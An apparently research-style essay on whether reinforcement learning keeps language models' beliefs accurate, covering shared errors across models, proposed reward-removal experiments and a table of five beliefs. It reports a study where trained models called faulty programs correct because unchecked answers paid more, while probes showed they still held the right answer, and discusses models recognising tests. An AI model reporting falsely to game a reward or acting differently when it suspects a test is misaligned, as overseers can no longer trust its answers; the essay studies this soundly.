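If two models give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret because models can share errors. Suppose each model answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right 84% of the time (0.49/0.58). If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree and are still right only 70% of the time.

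Real models share many of their errors:

- **Forecasts.** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events with known outcomes. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82.
- **Rough numerical estimates.** *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.83 between the errors of 15 small models. It fell to about 0.65 with methods that gave less weight to extreme answers.
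- **Rarely tested facts.** *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models about ten features of 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer 172 times.

Shared training text is a likely reason that models make the same errors. Other possible causes are misleading questions, wrong answer keys, and the similar training methods that developers often use. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to agree more often when both were wrong, so choosing better models doesn't solve the problem.

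Researchers could train several copies of a model on the same text and tasks, changing only random choices such as the initial weights. If the copies then disagree about something, neither the text nor the reward has fixed that belief. D'Amour and colleagues exposed underspecified models this way. If the copies agree, researchers could keep the text the same and change the rewards to see whether the text or the reward is responsible.

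### Remove the reward and measure what survives

The most direct test of whether accuracy depends on reward would use a subject with known answers, such as chemistry. Researchers would train one copy of a model with RL on many subjects, including chemistry, and another on the same subjects without chemistry. They would then ask both copies the same chemistry questions.

For example, the original model might answer 60% of chemistry questions correctly, the copy rewarded for chemistry 75%, and the copy rewarded only for other subjects 68%. Training on the other subjects would then have produced about half of the improvement. If the second copy scored 52% instead, its knowledge of chemistry would have faded without reward.

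No published experiment of exactly this kind seems to exist as of early December 2026, though some come close. Fan and colleagues removed the score for stated confidence, and calibration collapsed, but confidence is one kind of belief rather than a subject. Yin and colleagues changed which subjects they rewarded. Their model's score in advanced science was the same before and after RL on mathematics alone, but they had no copy of the model rewarded for science to compare it with. They also found that about 1,000 questions produced most of the gains on checkable subjects, so a small amount of reward might keep a subject accurate.

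Studies of forgetting give mixed results. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found, like Shenfeld and colleagues, that RL damages performance on other tasks less than supervised training does. But in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025), models got worse at two other kinds of task the longer they trained on one. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) offers a useful design for measuring forgetting. Researchers set aside isolated facts that a model already knew, trained it on other facts, and then tested it on the ones they had set aside. The study used supervised training, so it doesn't show what removing a reward would do.

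Any such experiment would also have to distinguish a loss of knowledge from a change in what the model reports. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives an example. A model says whether a program is correct or has a bug. If it reports a bug, it must supply an input that makes the program fail, and it earns a reward *r* only if a checker confirms the failure. If it calls the program correct, it earns *b* without any check. When the program is faulty and the model has a probability *p* of finding a valid input, reporting the bug earns *pr* on average, so calling the program correct earns more whenever *b* is greater than *pr*.

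Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar pattern in logic puzzles, where the unchecked answer was that a conclusion followed from given rules. On a harder set, they set *pr* to 92% of *b*, and after training the model correctly rejected false conclusions only 20–47% of the time. When they rewarded rejections at random, with the same average reward at the start, the rate fell to almost zero. On an easier set, a probe could still read the right answer from the model's internal activity after its honesty had fallen sharply, so training had changed what the model reported without removing the information.

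Even a well-designed experiment on a model's beliefs about chemistry might reveal little about its other beliefs. Pretraining text covers chemistry thoroughly, and rewarded work in physics or mathematics may also help keep those beliefs accurate. Beliefs about oversight and ethics have different sources of support, and researchers have no answer key for checking beliefs about ethics.

### Five beliefs, five tests

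The table applies the tests to five beliefs a language model might hold. "Measured" means researchers have run the test, or a close version of it. "Inferred" means the verdict follows from how training works or from related experiments, and "unknown" means there is no good evidence.

| Belief | Trace the score | Change the belief | Follow it through training | Compare models | Remove the reward |
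|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How a library function behaves | Inferred: wrong calls fail tests | Inferred: a false belief would break programs | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| The chance of finishing a task | Inferred: matters if declining or confidence affects the score | Measured: models trained to react as if incapable decline more often | Measured: RL on correctness alone leaves confidence too high | Measured: models share a tendency to overestimate | Measured: calibration collapses when confidence isn't scored |
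| Whether a session is a test | Inferred: in training the answer is nearly always yes | Measured: clear evidence that a target was real changed conduct | Measured: remarks about tests increased, but not the ability to recognise them | Measured: models disagree about whether outside services are real | Unknown |
| How often the model yields to pushback | Inferred: the score may depend on yielding, but not on knowing the rate | Unknown | Unknown | Measured: another model predicts it about as well | Unknown |
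| Whether eating animals is wrong | Inferred: the score depends on raters' opinions | Unknown | Inferred: the training examples probably set the answer | Unknown | Unknown: no agreed answers |

Beliefs about library functions most clearly affect the score, but researchers have rarely measured them directly. This gap matters little, because anyone can run a function to see what it does.

Most measurements of a model's beliefs about whether it will finish a task come from short questions, where researchers can easily compare confidence with results. Developers can make these beliefs affect the score by giving the model points for declining. If a success earns 1 point, a failure earns nothing and declining earns 0.5, attempting a task scores higher on average than declining only when the chance of success is above 50%. This scoring rewards accurate estimates of that chance, at least near 50%.

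The evidence about recognising tests is less complete than one might expect from the number of "measured" entries. Two of those entries concern whether a model's targets or outside services are real, which is a different belief from whether the session is a test. Højmark and colleagues measured a third belief, about what the grader rewards. Nobody has implanted opposite beliefs about whether a session is a test and compared the resulting scores in training.

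Developers could measure how often a model gives in to pushback and, during training, score its prediction of that rate. They would have to keep measuring the rate, because this kind of training changed the behaviour of the models Blandfort and Pawar studied.

Researchers could also implant opposite beliefs about the ethics of eating animals in two copies of a model and compare the ratings their conversations receive. If the copy given the belief that eating animals is wrong got higher ratings, this would show that raters prefer that answer, but not whether they are right.
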